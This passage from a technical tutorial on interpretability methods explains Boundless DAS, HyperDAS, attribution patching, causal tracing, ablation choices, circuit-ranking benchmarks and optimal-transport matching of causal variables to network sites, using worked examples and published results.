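z  ←  (1 − M) ∘ z_base  +  M ∘ z_source
```

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This resembles the learned masks that choose among fixed directions, but those need a separate weight for every coordinate. Boundless DAS needs only the boundaries because the rotation can move any direction into the block.

Wu and colleagues report that Boundless DAS reduces the number of training runs from O(n × m) to O(m), where n is the length of the vector and m is the number of variables. With 1,024 dimensions, an exhaustive DAS search would train once per variable for every subspace size k from 1 to 1,024, while Boundless DAS trains once per variable. In practice, a researcher would try only a handful of sizes, so the method saves far fewer runs than the formula implies. Each run also trains more parameters, because any direction might end up inside the boundary and the method has to learn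 the whole rotation. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, that is 16.8 million parameters, compared with 131,072 for DAS with k = 32. The formula also leaves out layers and positions, which the experimenter still has to sweep.

The learned subspace may be larger than necessary because the loss doesn't penalize its size. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) compares Boundless DAS with DAS on sentences where the model has to supply the right name. Boundless DAS did about as well as DAS for the position of a name and better for the name itself. For position, the Boundless DAS subspace took up about 15% of the dimensions and was spread much more evenly over the attention heads than the one DAS found.

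### Price comparisons in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt gives a lower and an upper price and then an amount, and asks for "Yes" if the amount lies between the two prices and "No" otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these right. The researchers proposed four causal models, all of which solve the task:

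| Causal model | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus: is it below the upper price? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of prices as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

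Suppose the question in the base is whether 1.50 is between 2.50 and 7.50, and in the source it is whether 9.50 is between 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are "No". But 9.50 is above its lower price, and swapping that fact into the base should change the output to "Yes", because 1.50 is below 7.50. As with the adder, the predicted output differs from both original outputs.

The researchers trained a subspace at every fifth layer from 0 to 30 and at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They added the token just before the amount as a control, since no site there should score high. For the first two causal models, scores were high around layer 10 just after the amount and in later layers at the final token, but low at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca makes the price comparisons at the first group of sites and later copies the results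 to the second. For the other two causal models, the scores were spread over all positions without a clear pattern.

They then tested the learned subspaces on new prompts without retraining them. A subspace trained on prices from 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on prices from 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.83 when they put irrelevant sentences before the prompt, and also when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Alpaca's accuracy was 0.84 in both cases. In a copy of the underlying model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the more common answer. The IIA of that subspace fell to 0 on every changed prompt. The transfer to new prompts is therefore better evidence than the original IIA of 0.90 that the Alpaca subspaces represent the comparisons.

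In runs where the boundary didn't shrink to zero, each variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions. One run took about an hour and a half on an A100 GPU. The whole study, which covered one task and seven of the 32 layers, took about two weeks on 16 of these GPUs.

### HyperDAS: learning the position

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of token position in *HyperDAS*. They tested the method on *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. A city's attributes, for instance, include its country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the continent should make the model output "Asia". The same swap into "People in Paris speak" should leave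 the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues found that DAS does poorly on Iso when trained only on swaps that should change the answer. They added swaps that should leave the answer unchanged to the loss and called the result multi-task DAS (MDAS). On Llama2-7B, this raised the Disentangle score from 57.3 to 65.6 on new prompts. Some pairs, such as country and language, remained hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, so the model may not store them separately. They tested all 32 layers but only the last token of the entity's name, and noted that the information may be spread over more tokens.

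HyperDAS replaces that fixed choice with a hypernetwork, a second network whose outputs set up the intervention on the first. It works in four stages:

1. A transformer with eight blocks reads a description such as "the country of a city". It can also attend to the target model's activations on the base and the source, at every layer. Its output is a single vector that encodes the request.
2. Using this vector, the hypernetwork scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and gives each base token an extra option of no intervention. Write G[b, c] for the score of base token b with source token c. The replacement for base token b is then a weighted mixture, G[b, none] h_b + Σ G[b, c] h′_c, summed over the source tokens.
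3. The hypernetwork also computes a vector v, which modifies a learned subspace W₀ shared by all requests. The new subspace is W = (I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv) W₀, a reflection (a Householder transformation) that keeps the columns at right angles.
4. The swap copies the part of the mixture that lies in W into the base vector.

Training needs the soft mixture because a hard choice of tokens has no gradient. In the final test, each base token takes its value from at most one source token, and each source token supplies a value to at most one base token.

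The table gives Disentangle scores on Llama3-8B, each the average of the published Cause and Iso scores. Each method is shown at its best layer between 10 and 15. The symmetric version of HyperDAS encourages the hypernetwork to choose tokens by the same rule in the base and the source.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
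| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Published average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

A method that never changed anything would get about 50 on these scores. A symmetric HyperDAS trained on all five entity types at once averaged 54.8, with almost no successful changes, while the standard version averaged 80.7 in the same setting. Its training took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS on one city attribute, but it needs less memory than MDAS for all 23 attributes because one hypernetwork handles all of them.

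### Does HyperDAS find the variable or steer the model?

A network that takes both prompts as input and selects what to change could learn to produce the right answers without locating any attribute. Sun and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give an example. The base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", and the request is to swap the latitude, so the right output is still "Austria". A hypernetwork with access to the word "country" can learn to make no change whenever the attribute in the prompt differs from the one in the request. It would then get a perfect Iso score without separating latitude from country.

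They respond by hiding the mention of the attribute and every base token after it from the hypernetwork, which removes this shortcut. They also add a penalty to the loss for pairing one source token with several base tokens. On occupations, versions trained with no penalty, a moderate one and a very strong one all scored about 94% with soft mixtures. With no penalty, the hypernetwork copied one source token into most of the base, and with a very strong one it blended all the vectors together. Both versions failed once each token had to have a single partner, so a high score with soft mixtures is weak evidence about location.

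This deals with the shortcuts they found, but two other results make it harder to treat HyperDAS as a method for locating variables. For city names of three tokens, the standard version usually reads the attribute from the last token of the name in the source and writes it to the second-to-last token in the base. Sun and colleagues point out that if a variable had one location, reading and writing should both use it. The symmetric version uses the last token for both and does slightly better on cities, but its low score on verbs removes most of the average gain over MDAS.

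The other difficulty follows from the reflection formula. A reflection leaves every direction at right angles to v unchanged, so a 128-dimensional subspace, the size used here, keeps at least 127 of its dimensions. The subspaces for any two attributes must therefore share at least 126. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors v cluster by attribute, and suggest that this is how the method separates attributes. But any separation must lie in the one or two remaining dimensions or in the choice of tokens. Since v and the tokens can also change with every pair of prompts, HyperDAS supplies a rule for choosing sites rather than a single site that an experimenter could test on its own. Transfer tests like those on Alpaca, and a run on a model with random weights, would answer the objection more directly than the benchmark score does.

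### What is left to sweep

| Method | Directions | Size k | Token position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, MDAS | Learned | Swept | Fixed or swept | Swept |
| Boundless DAS | Learned | Learned | Swept | Swept |
| HyperDAS | Learned | Swept | Learned | Swept |

In the Gemma-2-2B example, Boundless DAS would reduce the 31,200 runs to 6,240. HyperDAS would reduce them to 390, since one run covers all positions and both variables, though each run takes more compute. None of the three methods learns which layer to intervene in. HyperDAS comes closest because its hypernetwork reads activations from every layer, but it intervenes only in the layer the experimenter chose. Sun and colleagues trained it separately at 16 layers of Llama3-8B and found that it works best for cities at around layer 15.

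## Ranking sites before training anything

A DAS sweep uses most of its compute on sites that don't carry the variable. Researchers can save much of it by first giving every site a score that takes little compute, then training only at the best ones. None of these scores measures quite the same thing as a trained swap, so the right site can still rank low.

### Sweeping with full-vector swaps

One option is to run a full-vector swap at every layer and position and measure how far the output moves. This doesn't require a causal model, only base/source pairs with different answers. Researchers usually measure the output by its logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and the logit difference m is the logit of the source's answer minus that of the base's answer. The share of the gap that a swap closes is

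```
recovery(s)  =  [ m( N( x ; s ← s(x′) ) ) − m( N(x) ) ]  /  [ m( N(x′) ) − m( N(x) ) ]
```

A recovery of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source's.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a name-completion task. The base prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which should continue with "John". The source prompt replaces the second "Mary" with "John", so it should continue with "Mary". Only swaps at the repeated name change the output in the early layers, and only swaps at the final token do in the last layers. Both results are inevitable because the prompts differ in one token and the model predicts from the final token. The middle layers are more informative. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves from the repeated name to the final token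 without passing through the tokens in between. An experimenter could therefore skip most of the grid and train only at those two positions.

The sweep doesn't show which variable moved, because the repeated name in this pair changes in both identity (Mary or John) and position (second or first in the opening clause). A source beginning "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" changes only the identity, because the repeated name is still second. Comparing the two sweeps gives some evidence about where the model stores the position. A single pair is also noisy. In GPT-2 small, a fixed bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total difference, and Nanda cancels it by running each pair in both directions.

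For Gemma-2-2B and a 40-token prompt, a sweep with 50 pairs takes 1,040 × 50 = 52,000 altered runs. That is fewer than the 60,000 that DAS needed for one site in the earlier example.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model holds a fact. It requires only one prompt, because random noise takes the place of a second. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure:

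1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with noise added to the vectors that represent "Space Needle" at the input. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. During the noised run, restore one recorded vector and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

```
tracing effect  =  P( Seattle | noised prompt, vector restored )  −  P( Seattle | noised prompt )
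```

This is an interchange intervention with the noised prompt as the base and the original as the source. But the noised subject doesn't correspond to another landmark in some other city, so a causal model assigns its variables no values for that prompt. A large tracing effect shows that a vector contains enough information to restore the answer, but it doesn't show which variable the vector encodes. Restoring a single layer often has a small effect, so researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together, which makes the location less precise.

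The ranking also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the subject. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson replaced the noise with a trained constant vector. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five attention layers at a time at the final token. With the constant, the best group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% for the best group under noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore gave a flatter ranking that made unimportant layers look moderately useful.

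### Estimating the sweep from gradients

Real swaps require many more runs when the sites are small. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so swapping each head at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 runs for a single pair. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It treats the rest of the network as linear near the base run, so the effect of a swap is the change at the site multiplied by the gradient of the output measure:

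```
estimated effect(s)  =  ( s(x′) − s(x) ) · ∂m/∂s      (gradient taken on the base run)
```

The method takes one forward pass on the base input, one forward pass on the source input, and one backward pass that gives the gradient at every site at once. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold for the heads of GPT-2 XL.

The estimate for a vector is the sum of the estimates for its coordinates, so ranking single coordinates or principal components takes almost no extra compute. However, the sum can be close to zero at a good site because the terms cancel. Suppose the source differs from the base by (1, 1) at some site and the gradient there is (1, −1). The estimated effect of swapping the full vector is 0, but the estimated effect of swapping only the first coordinate is 1. Actually running the full-vector swap can miss a good site for the same reason. If two variables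 at a site push the output in opposite directions, copying both can leave the output unchanged, even though swapping within a trained subspace could change either one separately.

Kramár and colleagues rank all sites by the size of their attribution patching estimates, then run real swaps from the top of the list down. The swaps expose any site with a high estimate and no real effect, but not the sites that the estimate wrongly ranked low, so most of their work concerns these false negatives.

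### Where the gradient estimate fails

Saturated attention is one cause of false negatives, because an attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose only two tokens compete, and the attention score is 6 on the base and −2 on the source. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at the base is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, and the site ranks far down the list despite its large effect.

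Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between base and source. With Z points, and δ for the difference s(x′) − s(x), the estimate is

```
estimated effect(s)  =  δ · (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂s  at  s(x) + α_k δ,     0 < α_k < 1
```

In the attention example, five evenly spaced gradients give −0.89, close to the true −0.88. Mueller and colleagues tested two versions with five points. One moves the input embeddings step by step from base to source, and the number of passes it needs is proportional to Z. The other moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so the number of passes also grows with the number of layers.

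False negatives also arise when a site affects the output along two routes that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through later layers is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by a tenth, as −0.99, reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To catch such sites, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution to the gradient removed each time, then average the absolute estimates. To correct for saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the linear approximation only after that point. On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important sites with less compute than every alternative they tried, and the corrections generally reduced the number of missed sites. They also swap random groups of the low-ranked sites to statistically bound the largest effect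 still missing.

Nanda found the estimate decent for head outputs but bad for residual-stream vectors, where a swap changes much more at once. This is the more serious problem for interchange experiments, because the residual stream is their most common site. One possible cause was layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a component reads it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 models. The estimates on the residual stream did not improve, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

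Two more recent papers change how the estimate is calculated. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two forward passes and one backward pass but replaces the ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for distributing an output over the components that produced it. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI, this raised the correlation with real swaps from 0.006 to 0.956. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. One Hessian-vector product, roughly an extra differentiation along δ, gives this term without computing the whole matrix.

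The size of the error is hard to predict for a new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and real effects in two models that control robots, and found a rank correlation of 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5. An experimenter should therefore run real swaps on a sample of sites before relying on the estimate. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues suggest running real swaps at every site, because there are fewer sites and the approximation is doubtful. In the residual stream, that means running a real swap at each layer and position, and using gradients only for heads, neurons and coordinates.

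### Probes as selectors

A linear probe takes even less compute because it requires no swaps. The experimenter runs the model once on each input, fits a linear classifier or regression at every site, and scores each site by the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

A probe's accuracy is evidence that a site contains the information, but not that the network uses it, as the 2021 experiments by Geiger and colleagues showed. For example, suppose two coordinates at a site both hold the variable, and later layers read only the first. A probe that relies entirely on the second is perfectly accurate, but swapping values along its direction doesn't change the output. A probe can also compute a variable that the network hasn't computed yet. In the three-digit adder, a linear probe can predict a + b exactly at a site that holds a and b as separate coordinates, because a sum is a linear function. More flexible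 probes can compute even more, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* raises the same concern about non-linear featurizers.

High probe accuracy is a weak reason to keep a site, and low accuracy is a better but still inconclusive reason to drop one. A swap copies a value without decoding it, so it can work even if the variable has a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Choosing the replacement value

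All the intervention scores depend on the value that replaces the original. Many studies ablate each component, replacing its value with one that lacks the relevant information, and rank components by how much the output worsens. Li and Janson compared six replacements for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI. In their counterfactual version, the replacement comes from the same sentence with different names. The table shows how closely each of the other rankings matches the counterfactual ranking.

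| Replacement | Value used | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over the task's inputs | 0.825 |
| Resample | Value on a random input from the task | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over counterfactual inputs | 0.833 |
| Optimal | A trained constant | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that keeps the network's output closest to the original:

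```
a*  =  the constant a that minimises the average of  loss( N( x ; s ← a ), N(x) )
```

They argue that other replacements mix two effects. Deleting information hurts the output, but the new value may also disrupt later layers by conveying something false or clashing with the rest of the network's state. The best constant minimizes the second effect. For the median component, the effect measured with the best constant was 11.1% of the effect measured with zeros and 33.0% of the effect measured with means, so on this account most of the apparent importance under those two methods came from the disruption caused by the new value.

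An interchange experiment needs the counterfactual ranking. In the three-digit adder, some component may detect only that the prompt is a sum. Ablating it could ruin the output, so it would rank high under zero or mean ablation. But its value is the same in the base and the source, so swapping it changes nothing and its counterfactual score is 0. Li and Janson object that counterfactual inputs take ingenuity to construct and don't exist for every task. This matters less here because the researcher already needs base/source pairs to test the causal model.

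### Circuit rankings in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

The largest comparison of these rankings comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections (edges) that is enough to perform a task. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the gradient estimate to edges and kept the highest-scoring ones. This method, now called edge attribution patching, was a baseline in the circuit track of the 2025 shared task.

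The track scores a ranking by building circuits of increasing size from it and ablating everything else. Let m be the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and counterfactual inputs, C_k the circuit with a share k of the edges, N the full network and ∅ the network with every edge ablated. Faithfulness and the two metrics are then

```
f(k)  =  [ m(C_k) − m(∅) ]  /  [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

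CPR   =  ∫ f(k) dk              (from k = 0 to 1; higher is better)
CMD   =  ∫ | 1 − f(k) | dk      (from k = 0 to 1; 0 is best)
```

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that favour the right answer, including those that favour it more strongly than the full network does. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises departures from the full network in either direction. If f were 1.2 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2.

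Mueller and colleagues approximate both integrals from a few circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, with none between 50% and 100%. A ranking that recovers nothing until the circuit is complete would get a CMD of about 0.75 and a CPR of about 0.25, and random rankings do have a CMD of about 0.75. If f stays between 0 and 1, circuits with less than a tenth of the edges can add only 0.1 to CMD at most, although someone choosing intervention sites cares most about the top of the ranking.

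The table gives results on IOI. All evaluations replaced the ablated values with counterfactual ones.

| Ranking method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Edge attribution, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution, optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Edge attribution, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
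| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Average of the three counterfactual scores | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Bootstrap filter and new selection rules | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

On GPT-2, changing only the replacement value lowers CMD from 0.29 to 0.03. Optimal ablation does no better than mean ablation, despite its high rank correlation in Li and Janson's GPT-2 experiments. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do best, partly because the evaluation also uses them. Their version of optimal ablation also differs from the original, since they trained the constants separately instead of together with the circuit.

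Some rankings reverse between models. Path scoring, which measures whole routes from input to output, ties for the best CMD on GPT-2 but comes closer to random than any other method on Qwen-2.5. By CPR, counterfactual values score higher than means on GPT-2 but lower on Qwen-2.5, where their 0.26 is about what circuits that recover nothing would get. Even exact swaps of each edge are unreliable. Mueller and colleagues measured a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. They used fewer examples for this slow method, but they also point out that the effect of each edge alone may not predict the effect of removing many together. Similarly, when a network keeps several copies of a variable, the effect of changing each copy alone may not predict the effect of changing them all.

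Ensembling mainly raised CPR. The hybrid ensemble, which averages the three gradient scores with those from a learned pruning mask, reached 2.43 on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for the best gradient method alone. CMD had little room for improvement and hardly changed. The bootstrap filter recomputes the scores on resampled training data and drops edges whose sign is unstable. The submission in the table combines it with two new rules for selecting edges, so the scores don't isolate the filter's contribution. The combination did well on most tasks, but its CMD for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution.

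The CPR of 2.43 and the CMD of 0.03 can't come from the same series of circuits, because within one series CMD must be at least |1 − CPR|, which here is 1.43. The circuits were presumably selected from the same scores in different ways, such as by taking the most positive edges for CPR and the edges largest in absolute value for CMD. An experimenter who wants sites that carry a variable should rank by absolute value, because a site that pushes against the right answer can still carry the variable.

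### Traced layers and edited layers

In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer with the strongest causal tracing effect is also the best place to edit a model. Model editing changes a network's weights so that it gives a new answer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right. For each fact and each of several layers, they measured the causal tracing effect, then used an editing method called ROME to write a false answer into that layer's feed-forward weights.

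The tracing effect barely helped predict where edits would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Many facts traced to layers outside the range researchers usually edit, yet editing within that range worked for those facts too. Other editing methods, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and a different localisation method gave similar results.

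A ceiling effect may explain part of this. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for fine-tuning methods and for other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In all these cases, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It contributed most clearly in a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer on a noised prompt, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

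Hase and colleagues argue that tracing locates the vectors that carry a fact during a run, while editing success depends on where new weights can override that fact, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Later layers can overwrite what earlier layers added, and earlier layers can change what later layers receive, so many layers might be able to store a fact that only a few actually store. They also credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, since ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

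An interchange experiment is closer to tracing than to editing, because it copies a value that the network produced and leaves the weights alone, so the 2023 result is not evidence against using swap effects to choose interchange sites. It does show that a ranking from one kind of intervention may not carry over to another, such as from full-vector swaps to DAS. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that the two kinds of swap reach the output differently. With the attention weights frozen, a full-vector swap kept 0.90 of its effect. Learned swaps also had effects outside the intended route, largely through the attention weights at the position where the model makes its prediction. A learned direction can change an attention score enough to redirect attention where the full-vector swap does not.

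Ranking sites by the IIA of full-vector swaps can also discard a good site. In the multiple-choice task, for example, these swaps can fail for the answer pointer even where DAS isolates it. A cautious experimenter would therefore shortlist more sites than the ranking seems to justify and also train at a few low-ranked sites chosen at random. If one of those outperforms the shortlisted sites, the ranking is a poor guide for that variable.

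## Matching causal variables to sites by optimal transport

Most of the rankings that take little compute measure how much a swap changes the output, but not whether the output changes as it should for a particular causal variable. Chang and colleagues measure both in Progressive Localization via Optimal Transport (PLOT). Over many base/source pairs, they record how a swap at each site changes the output and what changes the causal model predicts for each variable. They then match the two sets of records for all variables and sites at once, without computing gradients.

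### Comparing a variable with an activation

An experimenter can't compare a causal variable with a site directly. The partial sum P in the three-digit adder is a single number, while a residual-stream vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 components, and the experimenter doesn't yet have a way to translate between them. But changing P in the causal model and changing the vector in the network both affect outputs of the same kind, so the experimenter can compare those effects.

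An effect signature lists these output changes over a set of base/source pairs. For example, let the base again be (1, 2, 3) and the sources be (4, 5, 6) and (2, 5, 9). Setting P to its source value raises the causal model's output from 6 to 12 with the first source and to 10 with the second, so the signature of P is (6, 4). Subtracting the base output from the outputs given earlier gives the signature for each kind of site.

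| What the site carries | Signature | Squared distance from P's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | (0, 0) | 52 |
| a | (3, 1) | 18 |
| b | (3, 3) | 10 |
| c | (3, 6) | 13 |
| a and b, or their sum P | (6, 4) | 0 |
| b and c, or their sum | (6, 9) | 25 |
| a and c, or their sum | (6, 7) | 9 |
| All three, or the total | (9, 10) | 45 |

Only the right kind of site has a distance of 0. With the first source alone, three kinds would have tied, so signatures need varied pairs just as IIA does. For variable Z_i, site s_j and T pairs, the signatures are

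```
variable:   u_i  =  [ C( x_t ; Z_i ← Z_i(x′_t) )  −  C( x_t ) ]     for t = 1, …, T
site:       v_j  =  [ N( x_t ; s_j ← s_j(x′_t) )  −  N( x_t ) ]     for t = 1, …, T
```

A language model outputs a distribution over tokens, so the causal model's answer must take that form too. Chang and colleagues write it as a vector with 1 for the predicted token and 0 for every other token. If an intervention should change the answer from C to B, the causal signature has −1 at C and +1 at B. If a swap at some site moves 80% of the network's probability from C to B, that site's signature has −0.8 at C and +0.8 at B. The site matches well even if some pairs would need a stronger swap to change the answer. IIA, by contrast, measures only whether the top token changed.

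### Which pairs separate two variables

Chang and colleagues use three kinds of source prompt to separate the answer pointer (a position) from the answer token (a letter) in the multiple-choice task. For example, the base prompt might ask for the colour of a banana, with options A to D and "yellow" as option C.

| Change made in the source | Source's answer | Prediction after swapping the pointer | Prediction after swapping the token |
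|---|---|---|---|
| Colours reordered | B | B | B |
| New letters (H, T, P, X) | P | C, unchanged | P |
| Both | T | B | T |

Pairs of the first kind can't separate the two variables, because the predicted letter is the same for both swaps. The second kind separates them by whether the output changes, and the third by which letter it changes to.

The default signature for this task uses 200 pairs. For each site, Chang and colleagues take the change in the logits of the 26 capital letters and average it within each kind of pair. They subtract the mean over the letters, since adding a constant to all 26 logits doesn't change their relative probabilities, and rescale the result to length 1. Joining the results for the three kinds of pair gives a signature of 78 numbers.

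Rescaling removes information about strength, so a site that only slightly shifts the output in the right direction looks as good as one that changes the answer. Averaging can also remove most of the signal. Reordering the colours moves the answer from one of the base's letters to another, and if the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, these changes nearly cancel. Rescaling then stretches the small remainder to length 1. A site that carries the variable should have a remainder similar to the variable's, because both signatures come from the same pairs, but a handful of those pairs may determine the remainder.

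Two alternatives keep one number for each pair and measure only how much the output distribution changed. The first is total variation, ½ Σ |p − q|, where p is the distribution before the swap and q is the one after it. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which Chang and colleagues convert to 1 − exp(−KL) so that it stays between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning the distributions are the same. The corresponding causal signature has a 1 where the predicted output changes and a 0 where it doesn't. With either alternative, only the pairs with new letters separate the pointer from the token. The third kind of pair no longer does, because swapping either variable changes the answer.

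### The transport problem

Optimal transport goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Gaspard Monge. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) describes his problem with a worker who has to shovel a pile of sand into a new shape with as little effort as possible. The solution is a plan for how much sand to move from each place to each other place.

In PLOT, the variables are the piles and the sites are the places to fill. With m variables and n sites, each variable starts with 1/m of the sand and each site has to receive 1/n. Moving sand from variable i to site j costs the squared distance between their signatures. The coupling Π is the table of amounts moved:

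```
minimise      Σ Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖²        (over all i and j, with every Π_ij ≥ 0)
subject to    Σ_j Π_ij = 1/m             for every variable i
              Σ_i Π_ij = 1/n             for every site j
```

Row i of Π shows how strongly variable i matches each site.

For a small example, let two variables have the signatures (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first site has the signature (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9), so each closely fits one variable. The third site is irrelevant and has the signature (0, 0). The costs are

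| | First site | Second site | Irrelevant site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Variable 2 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 1 |

Each variable has a mass of 1/2, but each site must receive exactly 1/3. The optimal plan sends 1/3 from each variable to its own site. The remaining 1/6 from each variable has to go to the irrelevant site, so a third of each variable's row in the plan is assigned to a site that has no effect on the output.

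### Entropy and Sinkhorn iterations

Chang and colleagues solve an approximate version of this problem by adding a penalty, ε times the KL divergence between Π and the even table, which matches every site to every variable equally. Peyré and Cuturi show that the penalised problem has exactly one solution. As ε approaches 0, this solution approaches an optimal plan for the original problem, or the most evenly spread one if there are several. As ε grows, it approaches the even table.

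The penalty also makes the solution quick to compute, because it must have the form

```
Π_ij  =  r_i G_ij c_j        with   G_ij = exp( −‖u_i − v_j‖² / ε )
```

The table G is known, so only one factor for each row and one for each column remain to be found. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts with every c_j at 1 and repeats two steps:

```
r_i  ←  (1/m) / Σ_j G_ij c_j         (gives every row the right sum)
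c_j  ←  (1/n) / Σ_i r_i G_ij         (gives every column the right sum)
```

Correcting the column sums usually changes the row sums slightly, so the algorithm alternates between row and column steps until both are correct. In the example with ε = 0.5, the first row of G is (0.961, 0.039, 0.135). The row step scales it to (0.423, 0.017, 0.060), which sums to 1/2. The irrelevant site's column then sums to only 0.119. The column step raises that sum to 1/3 and lowers the other two columns, so the first row becomes (0.320, 0.013, 0.167). The rows still sum to 1/2 because the example is symmetric, so the algorithm stops after one round.

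So the row step alone puts 12% of each variable's total on the irrelevant site, and the column step raises this to a third.

### When most sites are irrelevant

No site can receive more than 1/n, and each row sums to 1/m, so one site can hold at most m/n of a row, for any ε and any signatures. In a 4-bit adder that Chang and colleagues also study, three carry variables are matched to four timesteps, so a timestep can hold at most 3/4 of a row. With two variables and the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a layer can hold at most 1/13 of a row, even if it is the only layer that carries the variable.

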